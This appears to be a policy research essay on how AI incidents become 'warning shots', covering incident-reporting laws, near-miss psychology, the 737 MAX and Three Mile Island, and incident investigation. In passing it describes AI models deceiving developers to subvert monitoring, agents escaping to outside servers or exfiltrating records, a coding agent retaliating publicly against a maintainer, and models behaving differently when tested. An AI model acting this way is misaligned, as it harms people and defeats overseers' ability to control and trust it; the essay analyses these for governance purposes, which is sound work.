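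California's law requires developers to report any "critical safety incident", and in AGORA's copy of the statute, one kind counts even if nobody is injured. In this kind, a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Other cases of lost control, and thefts of model weights, generally count only if somebody is hurt. If an agent escaped to another company's servers without deceiving its developer, did little damage and injured nobody, the developer would probably not have to report it under this law.

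### The people a warning shot harms

A literal warning shot misses on purpose, but many events described as warning shots harm people. If an AI-assisted attack on a hospital network kills twelve patients, safety rules should have prevented those deaths, whatever legislators later learn from them.

Some campaigners have hoped for a warning shot anyway. John Sherman, a former director of public engagement at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, said he hoped one would come within the year. "I hope something bad happens, and it's undeniable that AI caused it," he said.

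Presumably the thought is that a limited disaster now would be better than human extinction later. That is true, but it supports hoping for the disaster only if the disaster would lead to rules that prevent extinction. People who want frontier AI development halted share much of Sherman's fear, but they doubt that a disaster would lead to such rules. They have also rejected waiting for one because they think the existing arguments are strong enough to act on now, and this objection applies equally to hoping for one.

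The comparison is also too permissive. If an accident had a one in a thousand chance of preventing the deaths of eight billion people, then counting only expected deaths, it would be worth having even if it killed several million. Reasoning that can justify almost any number of deaths, among people who never agreed to the exchange, is a poor guide to what anyone should wish for. Anyone who wishes for an accident also has a reason to be less careful about preventing one.

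People can draft a law or set up an investigation team to prepare for an incident without wanting one to happen. They can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone being harmed, such as laboratory demonstrations.

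## Recognition of an incident as a warning

An accident or a laboratory demonstration can meet every condition for a warning shot without warning anyone. Recognition, the first of the five stages, takes four steps: someone detects the event, someone discloses it, investigators attribute it to a cause, and the people who hear about it see the cause as a general problem rather than a fault in one product.

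Suppose an AI agent working for a bank copies customer records to an outside server. The bank may not notice. If it does, it may keep quiet, or announce a data leak and blame an employee. Even if everyone agrees that the agent copied the records by itself, the bank's regulator may conclude only that the bank chose a bad supplier.

### Where the steps fail

Automated monitoring misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services that run generative AI, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Some harm leaves no trace in a developer's systems. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (Gomez and Machado) describes state-run influence campaigns that came to light only through national intelligence work and investigative journalism.

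Those who do detect an incident often have reasons to keep it private, since it may embarrass them or lead to a lawsuit. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, use the term "detection asymmetry" for this problem, in which AI developers see nearly all the early signs of danger but have the least incentive to report them. Reporting also depends on an organisation's priorities. Peter Madsen's research on two decades of unmanned NASA flights, described in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), found that near misses were less likely to appear in reports when NASA's safety climate was poor. A fall in reports may therefore mean that an organisation is becoming less safe.

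Disclosure can also come late. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles in a public database and found an average reporting delay of 170 days.

Attribution is a separate problem. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. An incident usually has several causes, and the people involved prefer to blame different ones. After a fraud with a cloned voice, the software company can blame the criminal and the bank can blame the customer. If nobody blames AI, the event does not meet one of the conditions that *Warning shots for AI existential risk* sets for an effective warning. Investigators need records of what an agent did and what permissions it had to determine the cause, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that current agents' memory systems may not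 preserve enough of this information.

In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), a book about American television news, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar studied how people connect a single case to a general problem. An episodic report covers one case, such as a family that has lost its home, while a thematic report covers the wider condition, such as a rise in poverty. In his experiments, viewers of episodic reports on poverty were more likely to hold poor people responsible, and viewers of thematic reports more often named society or government. The effect depended on the subject, since viewers mostly blamed unemployment on the economy whichever kind of report they saw.

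An episodic report on an AI accident would name the company, the engineer and the victim, while a thematic report would cover how often agents exceed their permissions and who checks for this. On the day of an accident, the episodic report is much easier to produce because journalists have one case and few statistics.

Statistics can also mislead. Abraham and colleagues point out that reports of AI incidents may increase because AI has become more dangerous, more people use it, or the press is paying more attention. They also describe how the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, published an informal blog post that called deepfake fraud a default business model. Four days later, the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. People can therefore infer a general problem from thin evidence, as well as miss a real one.

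### Why a near miss can make people bolder

Experiments suggest that people often learn the wrong lesson from a near miss. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. Depending on the version, the manager's decisions led to success, failure, or a near miss in which only luck prevented failure. Participants rated the manager in the near miss about as well as the successful one, and significantly better than the one whose mission failed.

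Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. In one experiment, described in their supplementary material, everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a final paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option.

Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this choice was not well explained as a reasonable response to evidence, although someone who has come through several storms unharmed does have some evidence that storms are less dangerous than they feared. People who knew about near misses felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They could therefore have estimated it correctly and still taken the gamble.

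Similar results hold for natural hazards. *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) reports that people who had narrowly escaped a flood or hurricane took fewer precautions against the next one. The research included both risk professionals and the general public.

Some near misses make people more careful, however. Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people remember as a disaster they avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, remembered as a disaster that almost happened. A homeowner may conclude that the house is in a safe place after a tree falls in the garden during a storm, but will probably call a tree surgeon if the tree falls where a child was playing a minute earlier. In Dillon's research, people were more likely to take precautions when the information they received drew attention to the harm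 that nearly occurred. She also cites a study of people in South Carolina who evacuated before Hurricane Bertha missed the state in 1996. The unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

An AI company's account of an incident can make people more or less cautious. Suppose an agent gets through three security barriers before a fourth stops it. The company can truthfully announce that its safeguards contained the agent, or that three of the four failed, and list the systems the agent would have reached next. Experiments on near misses suggest that the second announcement would make people more cautious, but they tested individuals facing storms and simulated missions. Dillon says that researchers still need to study how near misses affect groups, and a parliamentary committee may react differently.

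### Change too gradual to notice

Some dangers grow without any event that people would call an incident. Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues studied how people perceive one such danger, global warming, in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025). They showed one group of participants a graph of winter temperatures in a fictional town, which rose slowly with many ups and downs, and showed another group only whether the town's lake had frozen each year. On a ten-point scale, the lake group rated the impact of climate change at about 7.5 on average, compared with about 6.6 for the temperature group. The lake records made the gradual warming look like a sudden change.

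People also change their idea of what is normal. In a 2019 study, Frances Moore and colleagues analysed more than two billion Twitter posts and found that Americans remarked on unusual temperatures less and less as those temperatures recurred. Americans seemed to compare the weather with what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

Experts can get used to a danger in the same way. On many space shuttle flights, insulating foam came off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle. The shuttles kept returning safely, and NASA managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance matter. In 2003 foam made a hole in Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

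If an AI developer reported that the share of test runs in which an agent breaks its rules had risen from 1 to 2 per cent, few people outside the company would notice. A yes-or-no record, such as whether any agent escaped its test environment that year, would be easier to notice. But such a record can make steady change look sudden, and whoever defines an escape can choose the definition to influence how people react.

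### The 737 MAX: a warning that officials had calculated

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX, a model that airlines had been flying for less than a year and a half. Its software included a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pointing too steeply upwards. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on this plane that sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

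The evening before, another crew had a near miss while flying the same plane to Jakarta with the same fault. They switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. Their maintenance log entry mentioned faulty speed and altitude readings but left out the step that had saved them. Mechanics worked on the logged faults and released the plane for its next flight.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the 737 MAX, reacted quickly to the crash. On 7 November it ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on what to do if a false sensor reading pushed the nose down. Early in December its staff completed an internal risk analysis. They estimated that without a change to the software, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over some 45 years, an average of one every three years. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the congressional committee that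 made the analysis public a year later, said the estimate already assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds.

The FAA allowed the plane to keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Officials expected the new instructions to protect passengers during the months this would take. Only a few hundred of the several thousand planes Boeing expected to sell were in service, so a crash before the fix must have seemed unlikely.

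On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 set off MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software that automatically pushes the nose down. The pilots switched off the trim motor that MCAS controlled, as instructed, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand, and they switched the motor back on. The plane crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the 737 MAX the next day, the European Union the day after, and the United States on 13 March. The 737 MAX did not carry passengers in the United States again until Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors.

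After the Lion Air crash, the FAA traced the problem largely to the software and estimated the risk to the whole fleet at one crash every three years. Its experts had recognised the warning, but they kept the estimate inside the agency, so passengers and foreign regulators could not ask whether that risk was acceptable. Much of the public discussion meanwhile concerned Lion Air's maintenance and pilots. The plane's design became the main subject only after a second crash, at a different airline.

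The case also counts against the claim that an event's framing is set within 48 to 72 hours. The early focus on Lion Air lasted long enough to matter, but it changed more than four months later when new evidence emerged.

### Who must report an AI incident

Officials mostly depend on developers to tell them about AI incidents, whereas crash investigators can recover flight recorders and inspect wreckage. The main duties on developers in the European Union and California are as follows.

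| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some providers | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The AI Office | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets a schedule for companies that sign it |
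| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Both EU duties concern a "serious incident". Sidhu and colleagues explain that this means a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations has already occurred. California's SB 53 also mostly requires harm, except in its clause on models that deceive their developers. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a reportable incident.

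Outside these places the duties are much more limited. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, the 2026 survey that found no binding duty to report a near miss, covers the European Union but not the United States or China. Ten of its twenty jurisdictions have no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents. In the survey's framework, a working duty has an authority to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. The survey found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting, and 19 of them state no consequence. Within the sample, only EU law places a binding duty to report serious incidents on companies that provide AI.

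Two non-binding texts in the survey cover events that have not yet caused harm. The EU's code of practice defines a near miss, but a provider has to act on one only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the event materially undermines its case that the model is safe enough. The provider, which has the least incentive to report, therefore decides whether the event matters. Under South Korea's financial-sector guidelines, firms should report as soon as they fear an AI incident that could spread through the financial system. This is a better trigger for a warning, but it is voluntary and applies only to financial companies.

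The aviation industry routinely uses near misses as a source of information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of safety incidents. NASA runs it on behalf of the FAA, so people do not send their reports directly to the agency that could punish them. The California report adds that some aviation reporting systems offer limited immunity from penalties to encourage people to come forward. Confidential reporting could also help with AI near misses, but engineers would need protection from their employers as well as from the regulator.

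### Criteria written before the incident

If people judge near misses by how lucky they feel, it makes sense to decide in advance which incidents deserve attention. Gomez and colleagues developed criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and compared them with the law as it stood in April 2026. Assessors ask eight questions in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
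2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal model weights, or did the developer lose control? If so, the incident escalates at once, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assessors judge them together.
5. Did it cause a recognised kind of harm, at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
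6. Does containing it require countries to coordinate?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

An incident is escalated, shared in an alert so that others can learn from it, or discarded. Near misses usually lead to an alert.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents, some of them disputed. Five escalated: the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, two Russian disinformation operations, psychological harm among chatbot users, and the sexualised images that people made of others without their consent using xAI's chatbot Grok. At the peak, users produced about 6,700 such images an hour.

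Two incidents led to alerts. In one, researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes and obtained 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, a software maintainer rejected a coding agent's contribution, and the agent then researched him and attacked him publicly.

Three incidents did not meet the criteria. In the first, Indian authorities had stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The second, the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets, fell under the military exclusion. In the third, OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. This incident failed the first question because AI had not caused the shooting.

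The results depend heavily on judgement. The Grok images and the psychological harm escalated because assessors grouped many small cases and rated the total as severe. Yet the paper reports that neither reached level 4 in any single category when assessors applied the scale's numerical descriptions. The coding agent is an even harder case for anyone looking for warning shots about loss of control. It received only an alert, although it acted against a person on its own initiative and nobody had identified its operator or underlying model. Gomez and colleagues also chose the incidents and judged the results themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently.

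The test is more useful for showing what existing laws would miss. Gomez and colleagues identify four weaknesses in the EU AI Act and SB 53. The most serious for warning shots is that most duties begin only after confirmed harm. If thieves copy a model's weights, for example, the developer may know about the theft but cannot see what they do with the model. By the time somebody is hurt and SB 53 requires a report, it may be too late to stop the thieves. International health rules avoid this problem for certain diseases, since a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

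The laws also treat each incident separately, whereas EU rules require financial firms to assess computer failures together when they share a root cause.

Some thresholds are hard to apply under pressure. An engineer cannot easily tell from a log whether an incident breached "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". California's casualty and financial thresholds are clearer, but they exclude many incidents. A cyberattack that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both.

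Like the laws, the new criteria are still written for incidents that have a beginning and an end, but some harms continue at a low level among very large numbers of people. By OpenAI's figures, about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of a mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. Treating this as an incident would produce a constant warning, while excluding it would mean that such harm never produces one.

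Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and treat losses above a set level as a warning. Regulators could likewise monitor harm from chatbots and respond to an abnormal rise. They would first need common definitions and continuous data from developers. Developers currently disclose data only occasionally, and OpenAI and Anthropic measure overlapping but different things, so each company in effect decides what level of harm is normal.

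## Institutional engagement after an incident

Once influential people have recognised an incident as a warning, a body with a mandate may take it up. Someone is then responsible for calling witnesses, investigating or drafting a bill, and has some authority to do so.

A statement of concern, such as a minister calling an AI break-in "deeply worrying", does not require any official to act. A one-afternoon hearing that leads to nothing is harder to classify, but it counts as engagement because the committee had the authority to question people and put their answers on record. A named group with a deadline is a much better sign that work will continue.

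### What keeps an inquiry alive

The best-known account in political science of why governments take up some problems and drop others is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. Kingdon describes three "streams" that run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials notice that something is wrong, often because of a disaster or a striking statistic. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and criticise each other's, sometimes for years before a politician asks for one. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. A policy window is the short period when the three coincide and people who have put time and reputation into a proposal can get it adopted.

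A proposal may have to exist before politicians notice the problem. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can develop a solution from scratch, and that most policy windows close unused. According to SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, Kingdon thought windows close when participants feel they have dealt with the issue, when they fail to get action, or when the event that opened the window passes. An AI inquiry that starts without draft rules should therefore be at high risk of lapsing. If a committee spends its first year learning what an AI agent is, parliament may be busy with another issue by the time it reports.

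Thomas Birkland studied the disasters that open policy windows. His definition of a focusing event is narrower than Kingdon's. The event must be sudden, harmful and fairly rare, and it must affect a particular place or community. The public and officials learn of it at about the same time, so officials and established lobbies lose their usual head start. A company that discloses an AI incident three months late keeps a head start, because it has had that time to prepare its own account.

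Birkland, in *After Disaster*, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In the United States, an organised community of seismologists and engineers brought Congress ideas for preventing earthquake damage. Hurricanes had no comparable group, so members of Congress talked mostly about relief payments. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) reports that most focusing events change which issues dominate a policy field and can mobilise interest groups. Some groups try to expand the issue, while others try to contain it. After an oil spill, environmental groups may question the use of single-hulled tankers, while the oil industry may prefer to discuss the captain's actions. On this account, engagement lapses when no organised group keeps raising the incident, or when the groups that want to contain it are stronger.

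*Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" in how the public responds to problems. At first, experts know about a problem but most people do not. An event then alarms the public and makes people enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. Their enthusiasm fades once they realise how much a solution would require, including what they would have to give up themselves. They turn to a newer issue and return only occasionally to the old one, which usually remains unsolved.

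Downs thought public attention was most likely to fade when a problem hurts only a minority, when its causes benefit many people or a powerful few, and when it is no longer exciting to follow. AI incidents fit the first two conditions well. Most people who read about an escaped AI agent were not harmed by it, and many of them use the same company's products at work. Engagement is therefore likely to lapse once the burden of the rules becomes clear, even if the danger is as great as before.

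Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, complained that Downs had left unclear whether a government acts before or after that point. The timing matters a great deal. If the government acts before, the enthusiasm has already produced agencies with staff and budgets, which remain after the public loses interest. Peters and Hogwood tested the cycle by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they compared activity before and after the peak, it was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards.

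That figure should be treated with caution. One of the five areas was defence, which peaked in the decade of the Second World War, and the data before the peak covered only seven peacetime years. Moving an office between departments also counted as a change, even if its staff kept doing the same work. But the finding suggests that an inquiry should try to get a permanent office set up early, while people are alarmed and before anybody has worked out the cost of the rules.

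The three accounts can give different predictions for the same case. Suppose an AI agent disables the appointment systems of forty hospitals and a parliament opens an inquiry. On Kingdon's account, the outcome depends on whether anyone has draft rules ready before the next election. On Birkland's, it depends on whether patients' groups and hospital unions have the money to keep campaigning. Downs would expect trouble when the hospitals learn the price of safer software. An inquiry that continued for years without a draft or an organised group behind it would be evidence against both Kingdon and Birkland.

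### Knowing that a window is open

People often judge whether a policy window was open by whether a law passed. This makes the claim "laws pass when windows open" circular, just as "warning shots change minds" is circular if a warning shot is defined by its effect. Kingdon avoids this problem in principle because he allows for open windows that nobody uses, but this helps only if people can recognise an open window without knowing whether a law passed.

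Some policy windows are easy to recognise because they open on a schedule, such as when a law is about to expire and legislators have to renew it. When an accident opens the window, a researcher could use the first month to record which hearings are scheduled, how much press coverage there is and whether a draft law exists, and later check whether these predicted the outcome. Without this record, it is easy to construct an explanation after the fact.

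Historians have identified one window of opportunity that produced no agreement. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Zaidi and Dafoe, describes 1944 to 1951 as a period when governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive or extreme. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The danger was clear after Hiroshima and the proposal was detailed, but support declined as the Cold War began and states worried about their sovereignty, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

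Zaidi and Dafoe judged the window by what governments were willing to discuss, which is better evidence than what governments eventually signed. But Zaidi and Dafoe were writing decades later. A diplomat in 1946 could have seen that governments were considering the plan, but not how long they would keep doing so, and people who plan for an AI incident will be in the same position.

### Three Mile Island

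The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a precursor that never reached the stage of institutional engagement. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut the flow of replacement water. The incident did little damage because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent power and the operators found the open valve after about twenty minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactors at both plants, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the core. The company had still not sent its customers new instructions when the same thing happened at Three Mile Island.

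At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island. The reactor shut down within seconds, but its fuel kept producing heat. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then failed to close. A light in the control room went out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had shut, but it meant only that the control system had sent the signal to shut it. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours.

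Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water. The operators had learned in training to worry about overfilling the system, and one gauge seemed to show this was happening, so they cut the flow. The water level fell below the top of the core, and about half the core melted.

Very little radioactivity got out of the building. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, estimates that the two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 for a chest X-ray. The public alarm was out of proportion to that dose, but not to what had nearly happened. Officials contradicted each other about the danger. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and an attempted cover-up, had also opened twelve days earlier.

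Two weeks after the accident, President Carter set up a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its twelve members included a nuclear engineer, the governor of Arizona and a woman who lived near the plant. Carter gave them six months, and Congress gave them the power to subpoena witnesses and documents. The commission's staff took sworn statements from more than 150 people.

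The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not made mistakes. The commission also looked beyond the four or five men in the control room to ask why they had made those mistakes, and criticised their training, the confusing layout of the controls and the industry's failure to learn from Davis-Besse. It severely criticised the NRC for concentrating on large, dramatic equipment failures and paying much less attention to small faults that combine with human error.

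The Kemeny Commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners. Carter kept the five-member structure but replaced the chairman and gave the position more authority. The NRC issued no new operating licences for nearly a year. It demanded better training and clearer control rooms, stationed inspectors permanently at plants, and made companies work with state and local governments to prepare evacuation plans for the area within about ten miles of a reactor.

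The commission also told the nuclear industry to set and police its own safety standards. Companies had started planning a body for this before the report came out, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened in December 1979. Its inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants. INPO grades each plant and tells chief executives how their plants compare with the others, which can be very embarrassing for the executive whose plants rank last. Insurers also take the grades into account.

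An AI version of INPO might lack some of the conditions that helped the original. AI companies may come to expect, as nuclear plant operators did, that an accident at the worst-run company would hurt them all. But American electricity companies in 1979 mostly served separate regions and did not compete for customers, so they could safely tell each other about their failures. AI companies compete for the same customers and engineers, and a detailed account of one company's safety problems would be useful to its rivals. The electricity companies also knew that the NRC could shut a plant if INPO failed to improve it. INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how strict it is.

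By the end of 1979, nine months after the accident, the United States had a published inquiry, a regulator under orders to change and a new inspection body. Public attention faded later, as Downs would have predicted, but by then the regulator and the inspection body had staff whose job was to continue the work.

### Why no treaty followed, and what happened later

After the accident, France and the Netherlands sent observers, Germany planned safety meetings, and many countries changed their training and emergency planning. Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power a year later. None of this led to a treaty, mainly because the accident did no damage outside the United States and Americans could fix the failures Kemeny found through their own regulator. The accident also exposed no unwritten duty between countries for a treaty to set down. The International Atomic Energy Agency revised its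 voluntary safety standards, and in 1982 it started sending review teams to plants whose governments invited them.

Three Mile Island's international effect came after Chernobyl. While governments negotiated treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded their own body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989. They modeled it on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the US industry had set up after Three Mile Island, with inspections by colleagues from other plants and shared performance data. By 1985, INPO had spent five years working out how to inspect a plant in a way that its operators would accept, but someone assessing Three Mile Island that year would have concluded that it had produced no lasting institution outside the United States except some voluntary visits.

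Chernobyl pushed nuclear companies to form the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). They might have invented something similar without the example of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which was set up after Three Mile Island, though probably more slowly. In Kingdon's terms, Three Mile Island put a tested proposal into the policy stream, where it stayed until a worse accident created demand for it. An AI incident that seems to have changed nothing after a year could have a similar delayed effect. A slow response is still a concern, however, because the nuclear industry got its second chance through a catastrophe.

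### What an AI incident investigator would need

The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the Three Mile Island accident, had legal powers and technical staff, and it was independent of the companies and the regulator it was investigating. The evidence also stayed in place, so cameras could still reveal in the 1980s how much of the reactor core had melted. The evidence of an AI incident is mostly computer files. A commission that started work two weeks after an incident might find that the company had overwritten its logs or replaced the model, perhaps for ordinary reasons. Governments could avoid this by creating a permanent investigator, or at least by requiring companies to preserve the evidence until investigators arrive.

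Besides records of the agent's actions and permissions, an investigator would want the exact version of the model, the instructions it had received and a copy of the systems it acted on. With these, the investigator could rerun the incident, which is impossible after a plane crash. If the agent escapes in 30 of 100 reruns, but in only 1 of 100 after the investigator removes one sentence from its instructions, that sentence probably mattered. Reruns are imperfect evidence because a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

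Countries have already agreed on how to get evidence after a plane crash. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, the country where a plane crashes leads the investigation. The countries where the plane was designed, built and registered, and where its operator is based, may take part. The investigation is meant to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. Aviation rules also require airliners to carry flight recorders, which collect much of the evidence before anything goes wrong.

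In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has its own engineers and can subpoena records. It is independent of the aviation regulator, the FAA, which matters because the FAA may have approved the part that failed. Manufacturers and airlines lend experts who know the plane to the investigation, but may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order anyone to make them.

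The nearest equivalents for AI are the safety or security institutes that several governments have set up to test advanced models. Chatham House's paper on AI crises notes that the institutes get their unusual access through agreements with the companies that build the models. This can work well before a model's release, when a company may want to know what outsiders can find. After a serious incident, the company has to worry about lawsuits, and an institute that depends on its goodwill risks losing access to the next model if it writes a harsh report.

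Besides a formal crisis role for the institutes, Chatham House wants governments to prepare emergency powers to demand data quickly and to restrict a system's operation temporarily, with triggers defined beforehand and courts to prevent abuse. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. But the Commission also supervises these companies, so it might have to investigate its own mistakes. The United States avoided this problem in aviation by separating the NTSB from the FAA. An institute that had tested a model before release and found nothing alarming would face a similar conflict if the model later caused an incident.

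Even a subpoena may not reach the right company. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's summary of a meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, reports that investigators often cannot tell which AI system was involved, how it had been modified or where else it is running. One company may build a model, another adapt it and a third deploy it in a hospital, and their contracts usually stop them from seeing each other's data. Each can then plausibly claim that the fault arose elsewhere. Investigators would therefore need authority over all the companies involved and a record of who uses which model. The Future Society adds that regulators rarely have both the expertise to interpret what developers disclose and the legal authority to act on it.

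Several works in Hatz's review call for a single outside body with a clear mandate for auditing or responding to incidents. The NRC and the FAA are common templates, but each covers one industry, while general-purpose AI is used across many. If an AI model contributed to a plane crash, the crash investigators would be the obvious people to lead the inquiry. A central AI body might help them more by supplying specialists and laboratory equipment than by running a rival inquiry.

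AI also has no equivalent of Annex 13. If an American company's agent damaged a hospital network in Japan, neither country would have an agreed right to take part in the other's investigation. Chatham House suggests that allied governments form joint teams of technical experts. It thinks the existing network of AI institutes is the best place to start, because its members already test models together and some of their governments share intelligence. Governments probably could not arrange more than this soon, but joint teams would help little if an incident involved a model from a country outside the alliance.

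## Non-binding recommendations and pledges

An investigation usually ends in recommendations, and many responses to an incident go no further. A minister can sign a declaration without a vote in parliament, and nobody has to hire inspectors to enforce it. Companies have little reason to fight advice they can ignore. A statute might take years, but officials can issue recommendations while the accident is still in the news and show the public that they are doing something.

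Some investigators, such as the NTSB, can only recommend changes. Making them binding is up to a different body, which has its own budget and critics and may not agree that the problem is urgent.

### Step or substitute

Supporters of soft law think it prepares the way for binding rules. Liu (2026) makes this case in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, a US science policy organisation. Voluntary rules let governments and companies test definitions and procedures while a technology is still changing, and legislators can later make the useful ones compulsory.

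Liu's main example is the Cybersecurity Framework, a guide to managing the risk of computer attacks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published it in 2014 on President Obama's orders as voluntary guidance for private companies that run critical infrastructure. In 2016 officials reorganised the yearly security audits of government agencies around the framework's five functions. A year later President Trump required the agencies to use it and to report on their progress within 90 days. An agency that did badly risked losing part of its computer budget. Government contractors had to use the framework too, and states such as Ohio gave companies a defence against lawsuits over stolen data if their security programmes were in line with it.

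The voluntary guidance became mandatory, but mainly for organisations the president already controlled. The framework is still voluntary for private infrastructure companies, its original audience. Liu acknowledges this and contrasts the framework with the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles that Obama announced in 2012 and promised to turn into law. A draft bill in 2015 would have let the Federal Trade Commission enforce them. Industry called it excessive, consumer groups said it was full of loopholes, and no member of Congress would sponsor it. The government also had no budget or contract it could use to put pressure on Facebook.

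Liu thinks AI is closer to the cybersecurity case because the federal government is a large customer for AI. That gives the government some leverage, but a contract condition affects only companies that want the contract. A company could also presumably sell the government a well-tested model while training a more dangerous one for its own use.

The opposing view is that soft law reduces the pressure that would have produced hard law. The economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett described how this could work in a 2000 paper on industrial pollution. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so if an industry voluntarily cleans up a little, people may be satisfied enough not to campaign, and the industry avoids a stricter law. Under some conditions this makes everyone better off, since the public gets part of the benefit without a political fight. The arrangement is worse for the public when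 the danger is a rare catastrophe, because people cannot easily tell whether a voluntary measure has made one less likely.

Voluntary schemes may be a step toward binding law or a substitute for it, and both views can explain why a scheme exists and no law has followed. On the first view, officials never planned the next step; on the second, the scheme made that step seem unnecessary. Telling them apart requires knowing how much support the binding proposal had before the voluntary scheme appeared. If a bill had enough votes but lost them after companies signed a pledge, and legislators gave the pledge as their reason, the pledge was a substitute. If the bill had already failed, the pledge had less to displace. Where a law does follow, and the voluntary scheme was a step toward it, the law should borrow definitions or procedures from the scheme and arrive sooner than laws in similar fields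 that had no such scheme.

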